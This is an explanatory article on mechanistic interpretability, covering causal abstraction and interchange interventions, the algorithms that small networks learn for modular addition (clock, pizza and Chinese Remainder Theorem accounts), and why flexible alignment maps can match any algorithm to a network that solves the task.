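# Whether trained neural networks implement programs or causal models, and what follows for interpretability

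## What it means for a network to implement a program

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. People choose the examples and the training method, but nobody specifies how the trained network should get from an input to an output. The network might still carry out a definite procedure that a person could write as a program. It might contain a model of how some part of the world works, or it might only fit statistical regularities in the examples. Finding out which is a central aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside networks.

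Engineers can read a program to look for mistakes, and can sometimes prove that it behaves correctly on inputs nobody has tried. If nobody can read a network, they have only test results to judge it by. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a network has a capability but not that it lacks one.

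A neural network is made of *layers*, each with its own *weights*, which are numbers that training adjusts. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes every sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The outputs are the layer's *activations* for that input, and each belongs to one *neuron*. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the *transformer*, which keeps a separate list of activations for every position in the text. Its *attention heads* compute how strongly each position should draw on the others and copy information across in those proportions, while blocks of ordinary layers, called *MLPs*, work on one position at a time. Both add their results to a running total called the *residual stream*, which later layers read.

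Every network is trivially a program, since software runs it by multiplying and adding in a fixed order. But that program has as many terms as the network has weights, often billions, so people learn little by reading it. The interesting claim is that there is a far shorter program whose intermediate steps correspond to something inside the network.

### Lookup tables, heuristics and algorithms

Addition illustrates the differences between a lookup table, an algorithm and a program. A *lookup table* for all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and gives each sum without calculation, but it has no entry for 1000 + 1. An *algorithm* reaches its output through definite intermediate steps. The column addition taught in school adds the last digits, carries a one where necessary and moves left, and these rules work for numbers of any length. A *program* is an algorithm written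 in a definite language, so that a machine can run it and a person can read it. The language may be Python or one of the RASP family, small languages whose operations mirror what a transformer's layers can do.

A network can also get arithmetic right by *heuristics*, narrow rules that respond to some inputs and favour some outputs without computing the answer in general. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes such rules in Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta. When the model completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron that responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an operand of a certain size. Each has a small effect on the scores, and together they give 158 the highest score.

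The distinction between a program and a collection of heuristics is not sharp. A long program could list every heuristic with its strength, and it would have intermediate steps of a sort. But it would lack generality, because each rule would cover only certain inputs, and none would apply to inputs for which training supplied no rule.

Outputs alone do not show which algorithm a system runs. Take the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits *a* and *b*, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm computes "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", then outputs 1 if either is true. The two algorithms give the same output for all four possible inputs, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted 56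 different formulas for XOR that use only "and", "or" and "not" and are at most three levels deep.

The two algorithms differ in their intermediate values. On the input 1, 1, the algorithm that uses "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*" has the intermediate values 1 and 1, while the other has 0 and 0. If an experimenter forces "*a* and *b*" to 0 while the first algorithm is running on this input, its output changes from 0 to 1. The experimenter can't make this change in an algorithm that doesn't compute "*a* and *b*" as a step.

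### Two questions under one name

Researchers use the phrase "causal model" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them.

A causal model can describe a network's own computation. Its variables are then steps inside the network, and it specifies how each step depends on earlier ones, including what happens when an experimenter directly changes a step. A network implements an algorithm if and only if the algorithm is a correct causal model of this kind.

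The other is the network's own model of its environment. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer criteria for such a *world model* in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. A simple function, such as a linear one, must be able to read a simplified state of the world from the network's activations. That state should not be just as easy to read from the raw input, since then the network has contributed nothing, and it should not follow directly from the output that the task demands. They do not consider good performance sufficient. A program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

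Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot vacuum cleaner whose controller holds a floor plan marked with the robot's position. A floor plan describes how things are. A world model is *causal* if it also gives what would happen under interventions on the environment, such as which rooms the robot could no longer reach if somebody shut a door. Li and colleagues leave the modelling of actions to later work, and they use "causal" more loosely, for a world model that affects the network's output. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when that neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one. The experiment shows that the network uses the information, but not that it represents what would please or annoy a reviewer.

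Whether a network implements a program and whether it has a world model are questions that can have different answers. A network that adds numbers may follow an exact algorithm but have no environment to model, and a network with an accurate map of its surroundings may still choose its outputs by many narrow rules. Studies of modular addition, small networks translated into short programs, arithmetic in language models, and model parts replaced by code bear on the first question. Studies of networks trained on planetary orbits and taxi routes bear on the second, as do theorems about what capable agents must represent. Work on a network trained on moves from the board game Othello bears on both, because researchers have looked for a representation of the board in its activations and then altered what they found.

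### Interventions and causal abstraction

Testing whether a network implements an algorithm requires a definition of implementation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their definition on describing both the network and the candidate algorithm as causal models. They define a *causal model* as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a function for each variable that computes its value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing forward until every variable has a value. A neural network fits this definition without modification, with its neurons as the variables. Logic circuits also fit it, as do Turing machines if the cells of the tape are treated as variables.

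An *intervention* replaces the function that computes a variable with a constant and lets the rest of the model run as usual. In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter runs the model on one input, the *source*, records the variable's value, and uses that value as the constant in a run on another input, the *base*. Each inserted value is therefore one that the model produces on some input.

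*Causal abstraction* is a relation between a detailed model L, here the network, and a simpler model H, here the algorithm. It requires a map τ that translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The relation holds if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(L under *i*)) = Run(H under ω(*i*)).

For a network to implement an algorithm, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. In the simplest version, *constructive abstraction*, each variable of the algorithm has its own non-overlapping group of neurons, and a separate map for each group turns its activations into a value of the variable. The description omits neurons outside these groups.

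### A network built by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, and some researchers have argued that it requires a symbolic procedure that neural networks cannot carry out.

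The obvious algorithm has seven variables, each 0 or 1. The inputs A1 to A4 stand for the four objects. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4. The output C is 1 if B1 equals B2.

The network has four inputs x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output y. Its first hidden layer computes

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

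so that h1 and h2 are both zero when the first pair matches, and exactly one of them is positive when it does not. The second hidden layer computes

- k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

and the output is y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4). An output of zero counts as "alike" (C = 1), and a positive output counts as "not alike" (C = 0).

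B1 in the algorithm corresponds to neurons h1 and h2 in the network, and is 1 when their values are equal. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 under the same rule. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. The table shows a base input, a source input and one interchange intervention, which replaces the values of h1 and h2 in the base run with their values from the source run. The matching intervention on the algorithm replaces B1's base value with its source value.

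| Run | x1 to x4 | h1 to h4 | k1 to k4 | y | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

In the base run, for instance, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. After the intervention, the sum before the last ReLU is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which the ReLU sets to 0. The hybrid run gives "alike", as the algorithm predicts, although both original inputs give "not alike".

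One success could be luck, but this network is small enough to check every case. The second hidden layer depends on the first only through the sums h1 + h2 and h3 + h4. With inputs of 0 and 1, each sum is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair. The output y is 0 if the two sums are equal and 0.01 if they differ. It therefore agrees with C for all sixteen inputs and for every interchange intervention on B1, B2 or both. Unlike the algorithm, the network retains which member of a differing pair was larger, but this information does not affect the output.

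The odd weight of 0.99 is needed only when the inputs can be other numbers. If the members of one pair differ by 0.5 and those of the other by 0.8, then k1 + k2 is 0.3, which by itself would wrongly signal "not alike". Subtracting 0.99 times 1.3 brings the sum below zero. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a larger network of this kind, in which a pair of arbitrary numbers encodes each of three shapes. That network has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. The paper provides code that verifies the match.

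Trained networks usually don't match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions on which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If base and source are always the same input, this reduces to ordinary accuracy. A score below 100 per cent can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except that it treats one differing pair as matching. We could say that it implements the simple algorithm with a mistake, or that it perfectly implements a slightly more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. Geiger and colleagues see a case for the simple algorithm even where it is less exact, because simpler descriptions may predict better. As a description gains exceptions, however, it becomes more like a list of heuristics.

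### When the steps are not in single neurons

The hand-built network is unusually tidy. When researchers trained a network on the same task by the standard method, they found no groups of neurons that matched B1 and B2. They did find a match after rotating the activations of a hidden layer, which means describing the same numbers along tilted axes. A small example from the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues shows why rotation can be necessary. Two neurons store two bits, but rotated by 20 degrees, so the first neuron holds about 0.94 times one bit plus 0.34 times the other. Overwriting that neuron disturbs both bits. An experimenter can instead rotate back by 20 degrees to separate the bits, change one, rotate forward again and let the network continue.

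A function that re-describes activations in this way is called an *alignment map* (the term is unrelated to AI alignment). Under the full definition of Geiger and colleagues, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network as re-described by some permitted alignment map.

Much depends on the word "permitted", as another of their examples shows. In a second circuit for the equality task, the variable D1 is 1 if the first pair matches. The variable D2 takes in all four inputs and computes the final answer in one step, and the output copies D2. This circuit gives the right answer on every input, but forcing D1 to another value doesn't change the output. Replacing h1 and h2 in the hand-built network did change the answer, so those neurons cannot correspond to D1.

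The second circuit can nevertheless be re-described so that it matches the original algorithm perfectly under interventions. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 when D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. On the base input above, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0. Setting B1 to 0 while keeping B2 at 0 means setting D1 to 0 and D2 to 1. Since the output copies D2, the experimenter has in effect set the new output directly. Many people would deny that the second circuit really runs the pairwise algorithm. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that it does in a minimal sense, because the re-description gives full control over the circuit, but they do not think that every true claim of implementation explains much. With no limit on alignment maps, almost any network would implement almost any algorithm.

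They expect a good explanation to predict behaviour beyond the cases already observed. Suppose a child has solved the task with shapes and faces by using the pairwise algorithm. The child should then also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided the child can tell them apart, because the comparison of the two pairs stays the same. If the child fails with arrows, the original explanation credited the child with too much. They cite similar experiments on language models. The models had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the experimenters changed the currency. Variables that researchers had located inside the models helped to predict which variants the models would get right.

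### How to test a claim

Researchers can test a claim of implementation in several ways, which differ in how much they establish. They can train a *probe*, a small model that tries to recover a variable of the algorithm from the activations, although a probe would also recover the idle D1. They can intervene by swapping activations between runs and counting how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They can replace a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts and connections that suffices for one behaviour, with ordinary code and check whether the whole network still performs as before. They can use the algorithm to predict the network's answers, including its errors, on inputs unlike those that led them to the algorithm. Finally, they can try to prove from the weights that the network and the algorithm agree on every input in a stated range, as the short argument by cases does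 for the hand-built network.

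## The algorithm a small network learns for modular addition

Addition modulo p is addition on a clock face with p positions, so on a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 gives 1. Interpretability's best-known example of an algorithm read out of trained weights comes from small networks trained on this operation. Researchers have since revised the account of that algorithm several times and still disagree about whether these networks all run the same one.

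### Memorization first, generalization later

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports on small transformers trained to fill in the gaps in operation tables, such as the table for division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table. It answered that half almost perfectly within a thousand training steps, but for about 100,000 steps it showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half. Its accuracy on the other half then climbed and was close to perfect after nearly a million steps. The researchers called this delayed generalization *grokking*. They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found traces of a circle, but they did not work out what the network computed.

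In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on addition modulo 113. Their main network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

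Their training included *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that weights stay large only if they keep reducing the error. Weight decay is a form of *regularization*, which means any measure that discourages needlessly complicated solutions. Without any regularization, their networks never generalized. Networks trained on 60 per cent of the pairs or more generalized without delay, while those trained on 20 per cent or less didn't generalize within 40,000 passes.

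Power and colleagues' division run did generalize without weight decay, though very late. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in the training method can act as a hidden form of regularization. The delay in generalization is not specific to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

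### Adding numbers by adding angles

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered has three steps, which it repeats for each of a handful of whole numbers k, called *frequencies*.

1. The network places the number *a* on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same for *b*. These are *Fourier features*, representations of a number that repeat with a fixed period.
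2. It computes the cosine and sine of the two angles' sum, using the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For every candidate answer *c*, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and adds up the results for all its frequencies.

The score of a candidate is therefore proportional to

Σ over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

and the network answers with the candidate that scores highest. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

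The second step needs products of two numbers that both depend on the input, but an ordinary layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. An attention head can compute these products because it multiplies what it copies by a proportion that also depends on the input. In the main network, two of the four heads did this, and the other two mainly amplified the features from the first step.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, and it can be computed with frequencies 1 and 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 is at about 257 degrees and 4 is at about 206 degrees. The angles add up to 463 degrees, which is equivalent to 103 degrees, the position of 2. The scores are as follows.

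| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would lead its neighbours 1 and 3 by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency lowers their values and widens the lead to 1.6. Using several frequencies is more important on larger circles. Modulo 113, a wave of frequency 14 gives a value of 0.998 to a candidate that is off by 8, almost the same as it gives the right answer. Frequency 35 gives that candidate −0.990, so the sum of the two waves rules it out. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

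### The evidence in the weights and over training

Nanda and colleagues first wrote the table of weights that turns numbers into activations as a sum of waves. Only six frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores over all inputs and candidates.

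They then altered the network and measured the change in its *loss*, a measure of error that rises as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. When they replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. Ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, should carry everything the algorithm needs. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. When they kept only the waves of the five frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent. The original loss was so small that these improvements hardly matter in practice, but they indicate that what the algorithm leaves out was mostly noise. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each,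 though the frequencies differed between networks.

Because they knew the algorithm, they could follow its growth during training. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the scores, and the loss on the training pairs with only those five removed. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorized answers without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them raised the loss on the training pairs more and more, as the network moved from memorized answers to the algorithm, but test performance did not improve. It jumped only in the last phase, between about passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution. Barez and colleagues describe a related explanation, in which a memorizing and a generalizing circuit compete under weight decay. It predicted that a network could later lose its ability to generalize, and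 experiments confirmed this.

The sudden jump in accuracy was therefore the end of a gradual process. However, researchers can't use these measures to forecast a jump, because the measures depend on frequencies that are known only after training.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, a 2026 paper on networks without attention, puts the start of the process earlier. It examines the *phases* of the waves in the weights, meaning how far each wave is shifted. In a network that adds correctly, the phase on the output side is the sum of the two phases on the input side. This relation was largely present even in networks whose training data contained so many wrong answers that they never generalized. Idealized networks built from the phases of these trained networks reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, while the trained networks themselves reached 0.40 per cent. Some of that accuracy must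 come from the idealized form, which researchers supplied, but the phases had to come from training.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why different training runs end up with different frequencies. A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency to some degree. The paper proves, for a simplified form of training, that the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports both grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers given as pictures instead of symbols.

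### Clock and pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. One was a standard transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally. Both networks placed numbers on circles and added perfectly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they ran different algorithms. They named the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the *clock* and the new one the *pizza*.

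The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, without multiplying anything. The midpoint lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, it lies in the direction of 231 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 463 degrees, which is again the position of 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1, at 51 degrees, is on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling its angle gives 103 degrees, the same position. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify that line. It can double the angle with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily.

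The weakness of this method is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre itself, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The score for one frequency therefore has an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A pizza network needs several circles, so that numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another.

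Because of the extra factor, the score of the right answer should depend on the difference *a* − *b* in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues defined a measure that is 0 if the difference accounts for all variation in that score and close to 1 if it accounts for almost none. The measure was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one. When they reduced each network to one circle at a time, the fixed-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For the fixed-attention network with one circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent.

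*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a check on artificial scores that follow one of the two formulas exactly. Clock-type waves accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in pure pizza scores, and the pizza formula fitted pure clock scores equally well. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm a network runs until someone has also tried the other.

Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Pizza networks gave way to clock networks at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher in wider networks. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks in these experiments arranged their numbers in clean circles. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues took as signs of further algorithms.

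### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both. Because 91 is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common divisor greater than 1, each pair of remainders matches exactly one number below 91. A machine could therefore add modulo 91 by solving two easier problems, addition modulo 7 and addition modulo 13, and finding the number that matches both results.

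Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six steps, so it has the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Each such group of numbers is a *coset*. But 59 and 113 are prime, so with either as the modulus, no frequency divides the numbers into exact groups of this kind.

McCracken and colleagues replace exact groups with *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Modulo 7, the order around the circle is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 at frequency 1 and 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 at frequency 2. For 5 + 4, frequency 1 gives the highest scores to 2 and its neighbours 1 and 3, while frequency 2 gives them to 2 and its neighbours 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. This intersection is another way to describe the sum of cosines in the table above. The abstract algorithm is to choose a few frequencies, have neurons respond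 to approximate cosets that contain the answer, and add up their outputs. It does not specify how the neurons combine *a* and *b*.

Their evidence comes from many networks with one to four layers. In networks with only MLP layers, they could replace every neuron with a fitted sum of waves in *a* and *b* without losing any accuracy, over a wide range of training settings. In transformers this worked for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. Networks trained modulo 66 tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, as expected if their method is close to the theorem's. The theory also gives a rough estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. If frequencies are chosen at random, about ln p of them are enough for an even chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other score by at least 15 per cent of the maximum. For p = 113 that is 4.7, and the network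 of Nanda and colleagues used five. In experiments with moduli up to several thousand, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues also offer a simple explanation for the strange curves that Zhong and colleagues found. The plots of those curves combined axes from two different frequencies. When both axes came from the same frequency, the numbers lay on a circle.

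Neurons fit this account too easily. McCracken and colleagues expected the exact theorem to apply, but loosened the definition of a coset when they saw that many frequencies did not divide the modulus. They acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave responds to approximate cosets in their sense, so finding such neurons shows only that neurons follow waves, which Nanda and colleagues could have accepted. The preference for exact cosets is better evidence for a link to the theorem. The logarithmic growth supports the idea that the network combines a few frequencies, but one would expect the same growth from the sum of cosines alone.

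### Which program is it?

Much the same group has since gone further and denied that the clock occurs in practice. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the first MLP layer's ReLUs in the two original networks of Zhong and colleagues. For neurons of one frequency, these inputs formed the same filled disc in both networks. Midpoints produce this shape, whereas a clock would have produced a bare circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, with almost no difference between fixed and normal attention. Only a network that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, had a different shape, a torus that keeps *a* and *b* apart. They still consider all of these networks members of one family because the disc is a flattened version of that torus.

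*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports networks trained on addition modulo 31 whose outputs identify them as clocks. They scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a measure for which Zhong and colleagues had found 0.85 in their clock and 0.17 in their pizza. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula barely improved the fit.

The two results need not conflict, because neurons that each have the pizza's weakness can compensate for one another. He and colleagues analyse an idealized network in which neurons square their input. Once the noise of individual neurons has cancelled out, each frequency contributes cos²(πk(a − b)/p) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which can be rewritten as

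½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + ¼ cos(2πk(2a − c)/p) + ¼ cos(2πk(2b − c)/p).

Summing this over all possible frequencies gives a high peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 3 and 1. The peak at the right answer has the same height for any two different numbers, although each frequency's contribution to it depends on the difference between them. In networks with only a few frequencies, this dependence would cancel less completely.

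Whether these networks run one program or several therefore depends on how detailed the description is. If a program is a rule for narrowing down the answer with a few periodic groups and taking the number they share, the evidence favours a single program. If it also has to specify how the network combines *a* with *b*, midpoints and products of cosines are different programs, and testing them requires intervening on different intermediate values. McCracken and colleagues compare this to cognitive science's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and how that procedure is physically realized. Each description predicts something the other doesn't. The abstract one predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, and the detailed one predicts which pairs will be hard for a network with only one circle left.

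### Why this case was easy

Few networks are as easy to study as these. Nanda and colleagues' main network had one layer and 12,769 possible inputs, so they could run all of them and inspect every score. The task has one exact answer for every input, and its mathematical structure was already well understood, so they knew to look for waves. Even so, they report that the analysis took a lot of manual work. Language models also represent numbers partly by waves, but alongside everything else they have learned.

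Networks trained on exact tasks don't always learn a solution that generalizes, or one that people can read. Power and colleagues tested x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and their networks only memorized the training examples, even when these covered 95 per cent of the table. Regularization also affected how clean the solution was. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. With the mildest dropout setting, the networks answered about 99.6 per cent of pairs correctly, but they used eight or nine frequencies, and the sum of cosines accounted for only 71 to 74 per cent of the variation in their scores.

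## Why matching a network to an algorithm can prove too little

Nanda and colleagues recovered the modular addition algorithm by studying a small network's weights, which took a lot of manual work. Researchers can also start from an algorithm and have a computer search the network for a match. The best-known way to do this is *distributed alignment search*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced. They tested it on a network trained on the equality task, which is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. The method can find structure that isn't visible in single neurons, but it can also find a match in a network that doesn't use the algorithm, or in an untrained one.

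### Learning an alignment map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the equality experiment. In their version, each of the four objects is a list of four random numbers, so the network takes in sixteen numbers. It has three hidden layers of sixteen neurons each, and after training it answers more than 99 per cent of new examples correctly.

1. The researchers choose an algorithm, for example the one that computes B1 (whether the first pair matches) and B2 (whether the second pair matches) and then compares them. They also choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates to reserve for each variable.
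2. The computer starts with a random rotation of that layer's activations.
3. It runs the network on a base input and a source input and rotates both sets of activations. In the base run it replaces the coordinates reserved for B1, say, with those from the source run. It then rotates back and lets the network finish.
4. It works out what the algorithm would output if B1 took its source value, and adjusts the rotation slightly to make the network more likely to give that output. The network's own weights stay fixed.
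5. After many repetitions, the researchers measure the interchange intervention accuracy on fresh pairs of inputs.

Sutter and colleagues used 1.28 million interventions to train each map and 10,000 to test it. The task has only two possible outputs, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. Researchers using this method infer from the outputs that the reserved coordinates contain the value of B1, without checking it directly.

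In the original experiment, this search found the rotation mentioned earlier, which reveals both B1 and B2. Geiger and colleagues take the match as evidence that ordinary training can produce the algorithm that psychologists had proposed for the task. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the search with rotations, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the first two. The network therefore seems to compare the objects within each pair early on and to have merged the two results by the third layer.

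Sutter and colleagues then replaced the rotation with a more flexible alignment map, a small neural network that can also run backwards. With this map, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. Whether a layer appeared to contain the variables had therefore depended on the kind of map.

### Any algorithm can match any network that solves the task

They also proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task if the alignment map can be any reversible function.

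1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
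5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision, even though one might expect a network to discard details it doesn't need. They also ran their trained equality network on 1.28 million random inputs and found no two with the same activations. The hand-built network described earlier violates the assumption, because its neurons h1 and h2 are both zero whether the first pair is 0, 0 or 1, 1. The third assumption fails in a language model that can never rank some words first, but earlier research found that this is rare.

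The proof in effect constructs an enormous lookup table. If the objects can only be 0 or 1, there are sixteen inputs, which we can number from 0 to 15 by reading each as a binary number. If the network's activations are different for each of the sixteen inputs, we can choose an alignment map that re-describes the activations so that every coordinate contains the input's number. We assign one coordinate to B1 and a second to B2, which leaves a third over. The input's number determines everything the algorithm computes, so B1 can be read from the first coordinate and B2 from the second.

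If the base input is 1, 1, 0, 1 (number 13) and the source input is 1, 0, 0, 0 (number 8), their re-described activations are 13, 13, 13 and 8, 8, 8. Replacing the base's B1 coordinate with the source's gives 8, 13, 13. No input produces this combination, so we can freely choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm outputs "alike" for base 13 with B1 taken from input 8, so we choose activations from which the network also outputs "alike". We do the same for every other such combination, matching whatever the algorithm outputs.

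The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist, and there are infinitely many because a tiny change to one leaves the answer the same. The first assumption ensures that inputs and swaps use only a small part of them, so each combination can have its own activation and the map stays reversible. The spare coordinate preserves the base input's number for later steps, and the construction continues layer by layer.

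We could fill in the table with a different algorithm's answers and the match would be just as perfect, because the alignment map itself does the algorithm's computation. The construction uses no information about how the network gets from inputs to outputs, except which activations lead to which answer.

### Matches in untrained networks

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried flexible maps on networks that could not have learned the algorithm. In equality-task networks with random weights, the most complex map was over 80 per cent accurate. Simpler maps did worse at first and improved as the network learned the task.

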